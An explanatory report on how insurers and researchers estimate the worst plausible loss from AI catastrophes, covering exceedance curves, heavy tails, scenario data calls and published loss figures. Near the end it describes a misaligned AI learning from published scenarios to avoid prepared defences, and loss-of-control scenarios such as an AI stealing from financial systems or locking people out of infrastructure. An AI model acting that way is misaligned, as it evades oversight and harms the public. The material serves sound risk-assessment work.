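# Estimating the worst plausible severity of AI-caused harms from simulated catastrophes

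## What a worst plausible loss is and why it has to be simulated

The worst plausible severity of an AI-caused harm is an estimate of how much a single very bad event could cost. The event might be a fault in a widely used model that stops thousands of businesses at once, or an attack on a power grid that an AI system made possible. Insurers, regulators and AI developers want the figure before any such event has happened, so they cannot calculate it from past claims. Catastrophe insurers have long had the same difficulty with earthquakes and hurricanes, so they invent detailed events, estimate what each would cost, and simulate thousands of years of them. Several groups of researchers and insurers now propose doing the same for AI.

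### Frequency, severity and the exceedance curve

Actuaries split a risk into frequency, the expected number of events of a given kind in a year, and severity, the size of the loss from one event, given that the event happens. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a proposal for estimating AI catastrophes that nobody has yet observed, begin with the simplest model that keeps the two apart. The total loss over a period t is

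X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the random number of events and each Z is an independent draw from the severity distribution. That distribution has a middle, which describes the typical loss, and a tail, which describes the rare and very large ones. An insurer can learn the middle from a few years of claims. The tail takes far longer to show itself, and it decides whether the insurer survives.

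The tail of a loss distribution is usually shown as an exceedance curve, which plots each size of loss against the probability of a larger one. The inverse of the annual probability is the return period in years, so a loss with a 0.5% annual exceedance probability is a 1-in-200-year loss. *Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), a reference chapter for the International Actuarial Association, distinguishes the curve for the largest single event in a year from the curve for the year's total. The two nearly coincide in the upper tail for rare and severe events such as earthquakes, because a year seldom has more than one.

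Suppose a computer simulates 1,000 years of an insurer's losses, and the six worst years cost $2.8, $3, $4, $6, $11 and $36 billion (invented figures). The upper end of the curve then looks like this.

| Return period | Annual exceedance probability | Loss | Simulated years with a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.5% | $2.8 billion | 5 of 1,000 |
| 250 years | 0.4% | $3 billion | 4 of 1,000 |
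| 500 years | 0.2% | $6 billion | 2 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | $11 billion | 1 of 1,000 |

A reader can use the curve to find the loss at a given probability, or to find how often the simulation exceeded a given loss. Insurers call a point on this curve a probable maximum loss. Clark and colleagues report that American insurers mostly use the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year points, and European insurers mostly use the 1-in-200-year point. The name is misleading because a larger loss is always possible. The chance of at least one loss above the 1-in-200-year figure over fifty years is about 22%.

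The financial term for such a point is value at risk (VaR). The value at risk at level q is the q quantile of the loss X, the smallest amount that X has probability q of not exceeding. In the example, the 99.5% value at risk is $2.8 billion. Expected shortfall is the mean of the losses beyond that threshold, E(X | X > VaR), which here is the average of the five worst years, or $12 billion. If the worst year cost $360 billion instead of $36 billion, the expected shortfall would rise to $76.8 billion, but the value at risk would stay at $2.8 billion because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

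The 1-in-200-year loss depends on how often events happen as well as how severe they are. If events arrive at a low rate of λ a year and S(x) is the chance that one event causes a loss greater than x, the annual exceedance probability is 1 − exp(−λS(x)), or roughly λS(x). With one event expected every ten years (λ = 0.1), the 1-in-200-year loss is the amount that 5% of events exceed. At half that rate, it is the smaller amount that 10% of events exceed. Two analysts can therefore agree on the severity distribution of AI catastrophes and still report different 1-in-200-year losses. Because the frequency of AI catastrophes is guesswork, it is clearer to report a quantile of the severity distribution itself.

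### Heavy tails

How far the worst loss can lie above the average depends on the kind of distribution. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates this with two strangers. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, an extraordinary total, they are most likely both about 2.05 metres tall, not 4 metres and 10 centimetres. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

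Height has a thin tail, so an extreme total comes from several moderately extreme draws. Under a normal distribution, the chance that two independent observations both land more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1.8 in a million, while the chance that a single observation lands more than six above is about 1 in a billion. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, so an extreme total comes from one enormous draw. The lognormal and Pareto distributions, the usual candidates for catastrophe losses, are both heavy-tailed.

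The distinction matters for insurance, which pools many losses so that no single one has much effect. Pooling gives little protection when one loss can outweigh all the others together, and Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped contract where a catastrophe is possible. He also points out that the most extreme heavy tails have no typical large loss. If a normally distributed quantity is known to exceed four standard deviations, its expected value is only slightly more than four. Under a Pareto tail, the expected value is a multiple of the threshold, however high the threshold is. An analyst who knows that such a loss could exceed $10 billion therefore still knows little about whether to plan for $12 billion or $50 billion.

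### Quantile, scenario or ceiling

"Worst plausible" needs a definition, and three are common. The first is a quantile, which is the loss at a chosen point on the exceedance curve. The second is a scenario, a specified hypothetical event with a loss attached. For example, the insurance market Lloyd's of London requires its syndicates to report each year what they would lose in a set of Realistic Disaster Scenarios. The third is a ceiling, which adds up everything exposed. Clark and colleagues describe a version that needs no data on past events and multiplies the total insured value in a region by the share that one event could destroy. The total before that multiplication is the upper bound.

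These can be very far apart. Suppose the invented insurer has $80 billion of insured value, which is its ceiling, and a 1-in-200-year loss of $2.8 billion. Its managers write a scenario in which a shared AI model fails for a week, and they estimate the loss at $6 billion. That happens to be the insurer's 1-in-500-year loss, but the managers could not learn this from the scenario itself. The ceiling has no probability attached either, and although it is a safe figure, it is usually too large to act on.

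Sources also define "probable maximum loss" differently. In the actuarial chapter, it is a quantile. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats software subscriptions with capped AI usage as a form of insurance, uses the term for a calculation under worst-case correlated losses, which is closer to a stress scenario. Anyone comparing two published figures for an AI catastrophe needs to know which definition each is based on.

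The size of a loss also depends on whose losses are counted. Clark and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that natural disasters caused $327 billion in economic losses in 2024, of which insurers covered well under half. The gap could be wider for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by a large group of insurers and AI researchers, suggests that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but in it the lost GDP is more than ten times the direct damage.

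### Why the loss record cannot supply the figure

For most insurance, actuaries fit a distribution to past losses and use its tail to estimate extreme losses. Clark and colleagues reject this method for most natural catastrophes because severe events in any one region are too rare. Florida has many hurricanes on record, yet the industry widely adopted simulation models only after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which alone made eleven insurers insolvent.

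Analysts have much less data for AI. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, there isn't enough loss data on AI catastrophes to estimate tail dependence, the tendency of many policyholders to suffer extreme losses together. Records of smaller AI incidents exist, but they describe the middle of the loss distribution.

A short record makes the estimate vague and also tends to push it down. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from Taleb. People assume that the past already contains the full set of harms, so nothing worse than the worst remembered event can occur. In Taleb's example, an engineer who builds a levee to the highest flood on record treats any higher flood as having a probability of about zero. But that flood exceeded the previous record, so the same method would have missed it if applied before it happened.

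If each year's worst loss is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of n + 1 years is equally likely to hold the maximum, so next year has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the worst loss of the previous n years. After twenty years of records, that chance is nearly 5%, whatever the distribution. The size of the excess depends on the distribution's tail, and it can be huge if the tail is heavy.

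Small samples also tend to understate the average loss. Taleb notes that in an "80/20" Pareto distribution, about 92% of observations fall below the true mean, because rare, very large values pull the mean up. A small sample will usually contain none of these values. This makes it hard to express the worst loss as a multiple of the average one, since the record is likely to understate both.

All of that assumes the underlying distribution stays the same. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that it does for AI, where the maximum possible harm may grow over time. Trout and colleagues already see signs of this in the AI incidents that reached the courts or the press, which went from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They also cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. If so, loss data several years old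 would describe systems quite unlike the ones now in use, and waiting for more data would not solve the problem.

Simulation partly makes up for the missing record. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves some events out of the last group. Those that remain are missing from both the simulation and the record, so simulation reduces the Lucretius problem but does not eliminate it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect that spelling out an implausible disaster step by step will keep people from giving it too high a probability, which can lower an estimate.

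*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* says the only way to get a tail-dependence figure is to calibrate it by analogy, for instance from cloud outages or faulty software updates. That seems too strong, because Carpenter and colleagues propose giving underwriters a detailed scenario and asking them to estimate its probability and cost. Neither source is a record of AI-caused losses.

### Who needs the figure

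Insurers need an estimate of the worst plausible loss to decide how much cover to sell and how much capital or reinsurance to hold behind it. The estimate also affects whether they can sell the cover at all. The standard test of insurability, which goes back to Berliner (1982), includes a condition on the maximum possible loss. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) apply nine criteria from Berliner to generative AI, and their version of this condition is that the loss must be manageable within the insurer's capacity. They find that this is one of the criteria generative AI fits worst, because its maximum losses are excessive, and they call simulation-based modelling a promising direction because data are scarce. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) condense the list to six criteria, one of which is that the maximum possible loss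 is bounded.

A policy limit caps what an insurer owes on one contract, but not its total loss from an event that affects many. Leung and colleagues identify the failure of a shared foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many products run) as the new difficulty, because it can trigger claims across many insurers' books at once. Insurers call this accumulation. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments rely on three model providers. An insurer's maximum loss is then the sum of the limits on every affected policy. Most insurers could not compute that sum today because, according to Trout and colleagues, most of the exposure is in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

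Legislators need a severity figure to decide how much developers should be able to pay and where the state has to step in. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tests whether developers could pay a liability of about $20 billion, which he takes as the limit of commercial insurability. He bases that limit on the insurance available, since the largest property and casualty policies run to the low billions and companies that hold several reach at most about $20 billion in total. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could pay. Many startups could not, and their victims would receive only part of what a court awarded. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These results have dated more than the test itself, because they rest on company accounts from mid-2025 that are well out of date.

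The $20 billion figure is about insurance markets, and Trout says he wants to stay agnostic about how large AI liabilities might be. If the worst plausible loss is $5 billion, requiring $20 billion of cover is excessive. If it is $200 billion, the same requirement leaves nine tenths of the loss with the developer, the victims or the taxpayer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) has the same gap. It recommends a private layer of insurance for ordinary harms by AI agents and a public or pooled layer for systemic shocks, and the boundary between them has to be set at some level of severity. Trout and colleagues therefore want reinsurers, Lloyd's and financial regulators to commission AI catastrophe scenarios. They think private cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, with catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for model developers and government backstops for losses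 beyond what the ordinary market can carry.

To estimate the worst plausible loss, an analyst writes many scenarios and estimates the loss each would cause. A computer uses these events and their rates to simulate a long run of years, and records the losses in a synthetic catalogue. The analyst then fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the catalogue and uses it to derive a bound on how far the largest loss could exceed the average one.

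## How catastrophe scenarios are written and selected

The US Treasury already runs an exercise of this kind for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays part of very large losses. There are too few past claims to estimate what the next attack would cost, so in an annual survey known as the data call, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it.

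### The terrorism data call

The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes the scenario. According to its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the first data call, in 2016, was voluntary. The calls have been mandatory since 2017 and have included scenario questions every year. The scenario is new each time, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

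*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, opens by quoting the 2024 scenario, in which a radioactive car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The blast releases 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and spreads it over 200 metres. A light south-westerly wind then carries it about 10 kilometres in a 90-degree wedge, with concentrations falling with distance. Insurers had to estimate property damage, business interruption and the medical costs of every insured employee in the affected area.

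The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) includes a scenario that combines a physical attack with a cyberattack. Terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres and an electricity substation. Property damage is 100% within 100 metres, 50% between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500. Of the insured workers in the zone, 40% die and the rest suffer disabilities in stated proportions.

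At the same time, malware the group planted earlier shuts down all US operations of a large cloud provider. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, another after 72 hours and the rest after a week. The average service is down for about three days.

The Treasury also sets the legal assumptions so that all insurers use the same ones. The plane and the malware count as one event, the government certifies it as terrorism, and no exclusion for critical infrastructure applies. Insurers leave out ransom payments, regulatory fines and legal liability. The Federal Insurance Office has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because such claims are hard to project. Yet by one industry estimate, they made up 12% of the losses from September 11. A data call for AI would need to include liability, since lawsuits are among the best-known AI losses so far.

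The insurers' answers are hard to add up because each is told to pick the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. This is prudent for a single insurer, but if half pick one provider and half pick another, their combined total represents both failing at once.

Three groups must answer the scenario questions: larger American insurers, foreign insurers that sell specialist cover in the United States, and captives, which companies set up to insure their own risks. Small insurers, those with less than $1 billion in both relevant premiums and surplus capital, are exempt because their answers would barely change the total. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who propose a similar data call for AI, put the response rate at 90% or above. The Federal Insurance Office reports that, measured by premium, at least 99.7% of the larger American insurers and 85 to 95% of the foreign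 ones responded in 2026, but it has no exact rate for captives. Small insurers' response to the rest of the survey fell from at least 86.4% in 2025 to at least 74.1% in 2026, but this doesn't affect the scenario results.

The total therefore covers most of the market, which is more than any single insurer could supply. But the Treasury asks what an attack would cost and not how likely it is. It has also produced only about ten scenarios since 2017, at one a year, and a simulation of thousands of years needs many more, each with an assigned frequency.

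### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want to fill both gaps for AI with a process they call dark speculation. One group writes catastrophe scenarios, a separate group of underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost, and the two groups repeat this many times.

They define a scenario as a graph. Each node is an event and its context, and each arrow between nodes is labelled with an actor (a person, a machine or nature) and an action. The arrows never form a loop, and the writer may not skip a relevant step. In one example, a terrorist obtains the design of a nerve agent from an AI model, makes the agent in a laboratory and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people ride before the system closes. The underwriters use the number of people exposed to estimate the loss, and the earlier steps to help judge the probability.

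A scenario is "counterfactual" if a different action in at least one step would have prevented the catastrophe. In the subway example, the authorities could monitor requests to the model or check laboratories for the necessary materials. Underwriters can then estimate the loss with and without the intervention. Carpenter and colleagues rewrite the Atlanta scenario as a list of five nodes, but admit the nodes are not in proper sequence. They leave open how much detail an underwriter needs.

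The full procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a scenario.
2. A community of underwriters estimates its frequency and severity.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into what Carpenter and colleagues call a process-knowable risk estimate.
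5. The agency publishes the scenario and the revised estimate.
6. The agency writes a new scenario and repeats the process.

Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the agency records everything and nobody forgets it, so events never move back. The agency should stop when another round would cost more to write and underwrite than its expected value.

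The process-knowable risk estimate is an expected annual loss from catastrophes:

λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I

Here λ is frequency, ξ is mean severity, and the subscripts stand for observed and imagined events. For observed events, λ is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and ξ is their average loss. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both figures.

The mean severity has to weight each scenario by its frequency. Suppose one scenario costs $1 billion and happens once in ten years, and another costs $100 billion and happens once in a thousand years. Each contributes an average of $100 million a year, so the total is $200 million a year. Multiplying the simple average of the two losses, $50.5 billion, by their combined frequency would give about $5.1 billion a year, roughly 25 times the correct figure.

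### What an analyst misses without scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues use this estimate to work out the cost of not writing scenarios. Suppose that imagined events of some kind happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average. An analyst who does no scenario work still notices each one with probability π, whatever its size. The events this analyst notices arrive at a rate of πλ a year and still cost ξ on average, so the analyst expects an annual loss of πλξ. The shortfall is

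λξ − πλξ = (1 − π)λξ

If such events happen once in fifty years (λ = 0.02) and cost $10 billion on average, the expected annual loss is $200 million. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing each one will, on average, count $60 million of that loss and miss $140 million. These shortfalls add up across different kinds of risk.

The algebra is sound, but the benchmark is the process-knowable estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters have exaggerated the frequency or the loss, an analyst who ignored the scenarios may be closer to the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues rule this out by assuming that such an analyst can never estimate the imagined risks better than the scenario process.

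In this model, the analyst underestimates how often catastrophes happen but has the right distribution of severity. Quantiles of the severity distribution are therefore unaffected, but the 1-in-200-year loss is too low because it also depends on frequency. At the full rate of 0.02 events a year, it is roughly the loss that 25% of events exceed, whereas at the analyst's rate of 0.006, it is the loss that 83% exceed.

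Whether an analyst notices a possible event probably depends on its size. If people judge the future by the past, as the Lucretius problem suggests, they will mostly think of events like those they have seen and overlook the largest ones. Suppose that 90% of the events in the example cost $1 billion and 10% cost $91 billion, which keeps the mean at $10 billion. An analyst who notices a third of the smaller events and none of the larger ones still notices 30% overall, but they count $6 million a year instead of $60 million and think the worst possible loss is $1 billion.

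The process-knowable estimate cannot supply a worst plausible loss because it is a mean. In the same example, it is $200 million a year whether every event costs $10 billion or one in ten costs $91 billion. Estimating the maximum requires keeping a separate loss and frequency for each scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the underwriters' loss figures average zero, so they leave the expected loss unchanged and only increase its variance. In their model, a more detailed scenario reduces this variance. Nobody can check the assumption because the events have not happened, and if underwriters generally guess low, adding more scenarios will not correct the bias. Even errors that average zero push up the highest estimate. If 100 scenarios would each actually cost $10 billion, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $3 billion, the highest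 estimate will typically be about $17.5 billion.

The estimate omits events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues expect writers to favour events that resemble familiar ones, are unusually dramatic, or fall within their own expertise. They recommend using varied teams and auditing how those teams choose scenarios. They also warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. A long list of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

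Unlike a hurricane, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might learn from published scenarios which actions people have prepared for and choose others. Malicious people could learn from the scenarios too. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, but this conflicts with the fifth step of their procedure and leaves fewer people able to spot what is missing.

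### Scenarios that frighten people too much

Scenario writing can also push an estimate too high. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a "red line event", a scenario with an expected loss large enough to lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. If both the writers and the underwriters overestimate that loss, the result is worse than if the analyst had never considered the scenario.

A single inflated estimate is most likely to trigger regulation in the early rounds, because Carpenter and colleagues average the results for each kind of risk over the number of rounds. Suppose a regulator would step in at an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and four rounds have given an average of $600 million. A fifth scenario, inflated to $5 billion a year, would raise the average to $1.48 billion, above the regulator's threshold. After 49 rounds at the same average, that scenario would raise it only to about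 $690 million.

In the more hopeful case that Carpenter and colleagues describe, the writers are anxious but the underwriters are not. The underwriters had no part in writing the extravagant stories, and they give them a frequency close to zero. This is why Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be separate. The correction works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the catastrophe gets larger, fast enough to offset what the larger loss would add to the average.

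That is an assumption about how underwriters behave, and Carpenter and colleagues call their treatment a first cut. Each added detail can only make a scenario less probable, but it may also make the scenario easier to believe. The assumption would be fairly easy to test by giving underwriters the same catastrophe in a short and a detailed version and comparing the frequencies they assign.

### AI scenario lists

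Lloyd's has used Realistic Disaster Scenarios for decades. In their proposal for an AI data call, Carpenter and colleagues compare Lloyd's scenario exercises with the Treasury's. The Lloyd's exercises cover climate, terrorism and cyber risks, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. The Treasury's cover only terrorism, but more than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, because the Treasury can compel them to. Neither method assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

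In January 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms in the Lloyd's market, published a list of 65 AI loss scenarios, sorted by class of insurance and mostly a single sentence long. In one, an AI navigation failure runs a ship aground. In another, an AI inspection system misses critical product defects, and the manufacturer has to recall the products. The entries give no loss estimates or probabilities, so the list works best as a prompt for underwriters to check which of their policies might have to pay.

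The association has marked six entries as removed, including two on accumulation and one on a power grid failure. The list still includes a systemic failure of automated vehicles, but it has no entry for the failure of a foundation model that many industries share. It therefore has the least coverage of the scenarios likely to cause the worst plausible loss.

Language models can produce many more scenarios. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used them to compare policies for reducing political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. They started with three stories about each harm, written by GPT-4 in 2024 and averaging 342 words. A language model rewrote each story as if a given set of policies were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then scored both versions from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people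 affected and plausibility. Political manipulation alone had over two billion possible combinations of policies, far too many for people to read a story about each.

On 18 test scenarios, the model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. In a larger set of 234 scenarios, the human raters hardly agreed with one another, with an average reliability of 0.07 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlations can still be high because about 36 people rated each test scenario, and averaging their ratings removes much of the disagreement. The model can therefore predict how a large group will rate a scenario on average, but those ratings may differ from the harm the event would cause.

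The scores have other limits as a measure of loss. When Barnett and colleagues repeated the scoring with two Claude models, the scores were consistently lower, but the differences between the original and rewritten stories did not change significantly. Those differences are enough to rank policies, but estimating a worst plausible loss requires the absolute level, which changed with the scoring model. A five-point scale also has a ceiling, so a $10 billion disaster and a $500 billion one could both score 5, and the scores would not show the heavy tail of losses.

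Language models are more useful for writing scenarios than for judging them, and *Dark Speculation* allows for machine writers. But a hundred scenarios from one model may be variations on a few ideas, so they need to be checked for gaps as carefully as a human team's scenarios.

### Choosing scenarios for a simulation

Scenarios used in a simulation must not overlap, because the frequencies of two scenarios can only be added if no event belongs to both. The Lloyd's Market Association's list is sorted by class of insurance, so its scenarios overlap. It has separate entries for a driver hurt by a self-driving car's error, for deaths in collisions involving self-driving cars, and for a systemic failure of automated vehicles. One faulty software update could cause all three. A simulation that gave each entry its own frequency would produce too many events, each too small, because it would scatter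 the losses from one update over several years. Sorting scenarios by cause avoids this, because each scenario then includes its losses from every class of insurance.

The scenarios also have to span the range of severity, because leaving out either the mildest or the most severe can make the worst loss look closer to the average than it is. The Treasury's scenarios are all disasters, which suits a programme for extreme losses but would distort a simulation. Suppose that five equally frequent AI scenarios cost $1, $1, $2, $6 and $90 billion. The mean is $20 billion, and the largest loss is 4.5 times the mean. If the writers leave out the three smallest because they seem uninteresting, the mean rises to $48 billion and the ratio falls to 1.9. If they instead leave out only the largest, because nobody thought of it, the ratio falls to 2.4.

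Finally, the writer has to state which variants a scenario represents. The chance that terrorists will blow up a cargo jet over those exact coordinates in Ashburn at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so an underwriter can only give a useful frequency to a class of events, such as all attacks that disable a large cloud provider for between two days and two weeks. Losses can still vary within that class. A scenario set on a weekday morning, when offices are full, poorly represents attacks at night, so the class needs a range of losses or several scenarios that each cover part of it.

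Expected losses should be added across scenarios that describe different kinds of event, but averaged across scenarios that describe the same kind. Suppose ten scenarios each involve a $10 billion loss that happens once in a thousand years. If they describe ten different kinds of event, the total expected loss is $100 million a year. If they are ten attempts to describe the same kind, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues use both methods in *Dark Speculation*. They define the loss from imagined events as a sum over the rounds, but divide by the number of rounds when they calculate the bias for a single risk. An agency following their procedure would have to decide whether each scenario it wrote described a new kind of event or one it had already covered.

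## How a scenario is given a loss figure

An analyst usually calculates a scenario's loss by multiplying four quantities: how much is exposed, what share of it the event damages, what each damaged unit costs, and how long recovery takes. Recovery time matters mainly for interruptions, and the first three are often enough for property damage. In the Treasury's Ashburn scenario, for instance, an insurer looks up the value of the buildings it covers in each ring around the explosion and applies the Treasury's damage percentages. Whoever writes an AI scenario usually has to estimate all four quantities.

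Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the loss from a scenario in which AI systems that run power grids cause months of blackouts. They assumed that 5% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months, or about 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 of lost value per megawatt-hour, the loss is $0.82 trillion (they print "billion", but the arithmetic gives trillions). With 15% of demand unmet and $15,000 per megawatt-hour, it is $3.69 trillion. They took the midpoint, $2.26 trillion.

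The unit cost comes from a Texas study and applies to outages of 8 to 16 hours. Using it for three months assumes that an hour without power costs as much in the tenth week as on the first day. A later hour might cost less, because people buy generators, or more, because businesses go bankrupt. An error in any of the four inputs carries through to the final figure.

### An outage at a model provider

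Suppose a company that supplies a widely used AI model loses its service. Every number in this example is an illustrative assumption.

| Quantity | Illustrative assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 200,000 businesses use the model in their daily work | 200,000 businesses |
| Unit cost | Each business produces $20,000 of output a day | $4 billion a day exposed |
| Damaged share | 15% of that output stops without the model | $600 million a day interrupted |
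| Recovery time | No service for four days, then half service for four days, equal to six full days | $3.6 billion interrupted |

Suppose the businesses make up half of the $3.6 billion of interrupted work over the following weeks, but spend $400 million on temporary staff and on repairing records. The direct economic loss, meaning the cost to the businesses that the outage hits, is then $2.2 billion, made up of $1.8 billion of work never done and $400 million of extra expense.

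Lost output is the fall in GDP across the whole economy. It includes the same $1.8 billion of work never done, plus the losses of suppliers and customers who may never have used the model. If each dollar of work never done costs those other firms $1.50, lost output is $4.5 billion. It excludes the $400 million spent on temporary staff and repairs, because their work counts as output. The two measures overlap, so adding them would count the $1.8 billion twice.

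The insured loss depends on the terms of each policy. If a policyholder loses S under a policy with deductible D and limit C, the insurer pays

min(max(S − D, 0), C)

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses this formula for losses caused by AI agents. It further reduces the payment according to the share of the loss the customer has agreed to bear and how clearly the logs show that the agent was at fault.

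Suppose 40% of the businesses have a policy that covers a supplier's failure, with a $5,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit. If the $2.2 billion direct loss falls evenly, each business loses $11,000, and insurers pay $6,000 on each of 80,000 policies, or $480 million. If the same loss falls on only a tenth of the businesses, each loses $110,000, and insurers pay the $100,000 limit on 8,000 policies, or $800 million. An insurer therefore needs to know how the loss is spread across its customers as well as the total.

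With the loss spread evenly, lost output is more than nine times the insured loss from the same outage.

### Published scenario totals

Published totals for other catastrophes range from hundreds of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, partly because they measure different things. In their proposal for an AI data call, Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that releases a large amount of radioactive material and costs more than $240 billion. The scenario is connected with the terrorism insurance programme. They do not say what share of the cost insurers would pay.

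*Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (Lloyd's, 2023) gives a figure almost 15 times as large for a cyberattack on a major payments system. Such an attack might destroy hardly any property, but Lloyd's and its partner, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, measure lost output across the world, as the gap over five years between GDP after the event and a baseline projection. Insurers would cover little of this loss. They collected just over $9 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in the year before the scenario came out.

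The $3.5 trillion is an average over three versions of the attack, which Lloyd's calls major, severe and extreme. The major version is a 1-in-30-year event that would cost $2.2 trillion. The severe version is a 1-in-200-year event, and the extreme version is a 1-in-1,000-year event that would cost $16 trillion. Lloyd's weights each loss by its probability, so the average is much closer to the major version's loss than to the extreme version's.

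Using the same method, Lloyd's (2024) estimates an average loss of $13.6 trillion for a pandemic, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of global GDP over the five years (*Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn*). Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre set the GDP loss at each severity level using modelling, studies of past pandemics, COVID-19 data and the judgement of academic experts. The losses therefore depend partly on opinion, and the loss at the worst level is almost six times the loss at the mildest.

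Lloyd's also publishes an "expected loss", which multiplies each loss by the chance that it happens, of $140 billion for the cyberattack and $396 billion for the pandemic. These figures already include frequency, so they can't serve as severity estimates. The period they cover is also unclear. Lloyd's describes the 3.32% probability of a major cyberattack as a five-year figure, but a 1-in-30-year event has roughly that chance in a single year and about a 16% chance in five. In a glossary, Lloyd's also calls expected loss "average annual loss", which suggests that the probabilities are annual. If so, the cyberattack's expected loss over five years is nearer $650 billion. The $3.5 trillion average would barely change, because all three probabilities would rise by similar proportions.

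National losses can be added into a global total only if they come from the same event. In the cyber scenario, one attack affects the whole world, so the national losses add up to the global total. For more local events, such as volcanic eruptions, Lloyd's estimates what each country would lose if the event happened there, so adding the countries together would describe many eruptions at once. National losses from a global model outage could therefore be added together, but estimates for a fault in a system that only one country's hospitals use would describe a separate event in each country.

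### Pricing loss-of-control scenarios

To compare scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios. Only 12 had an outcome specific enough to assign a loss figure. For six of these, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event. For the other six, they made their own rough calculations.

| Outcome | Estimate | Range | Basis |
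|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial systems | $3 billion | $2–5 billion | The scenario's phrase "billions of dollars" |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | None | US medical costs |
| Long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | $0.82–3.69 trillion | Value of electricity not supplied |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | $1–10 trillion | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan |
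| A security AI locks people out of infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | $1.28–25.4 trillion | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria |
| Terrorists release AI-designed pathogens | $14.4 trillion | $13.8–15 trillion | COVID-19 |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | None | The Great Depression |
| A pandemic kills 25–35% of people | $120 trillion | $100–140 trillion | $50,000 per death |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | $487–600 trillion | World wealth, and $50,000 per death |

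Many of these figures depend on the choice of historical comparison. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's GDP, so Stix and colleagues set the upper figure for the infrastructure scenario at 87% of US GDP. Maria destroyed homes and power lines, whereas an AI system that locks administrators out of hospital computers would leave the buildings standing. Scaling up the damage from Hurricane Sandy in a similar way gives a loss only a twentieth as large.

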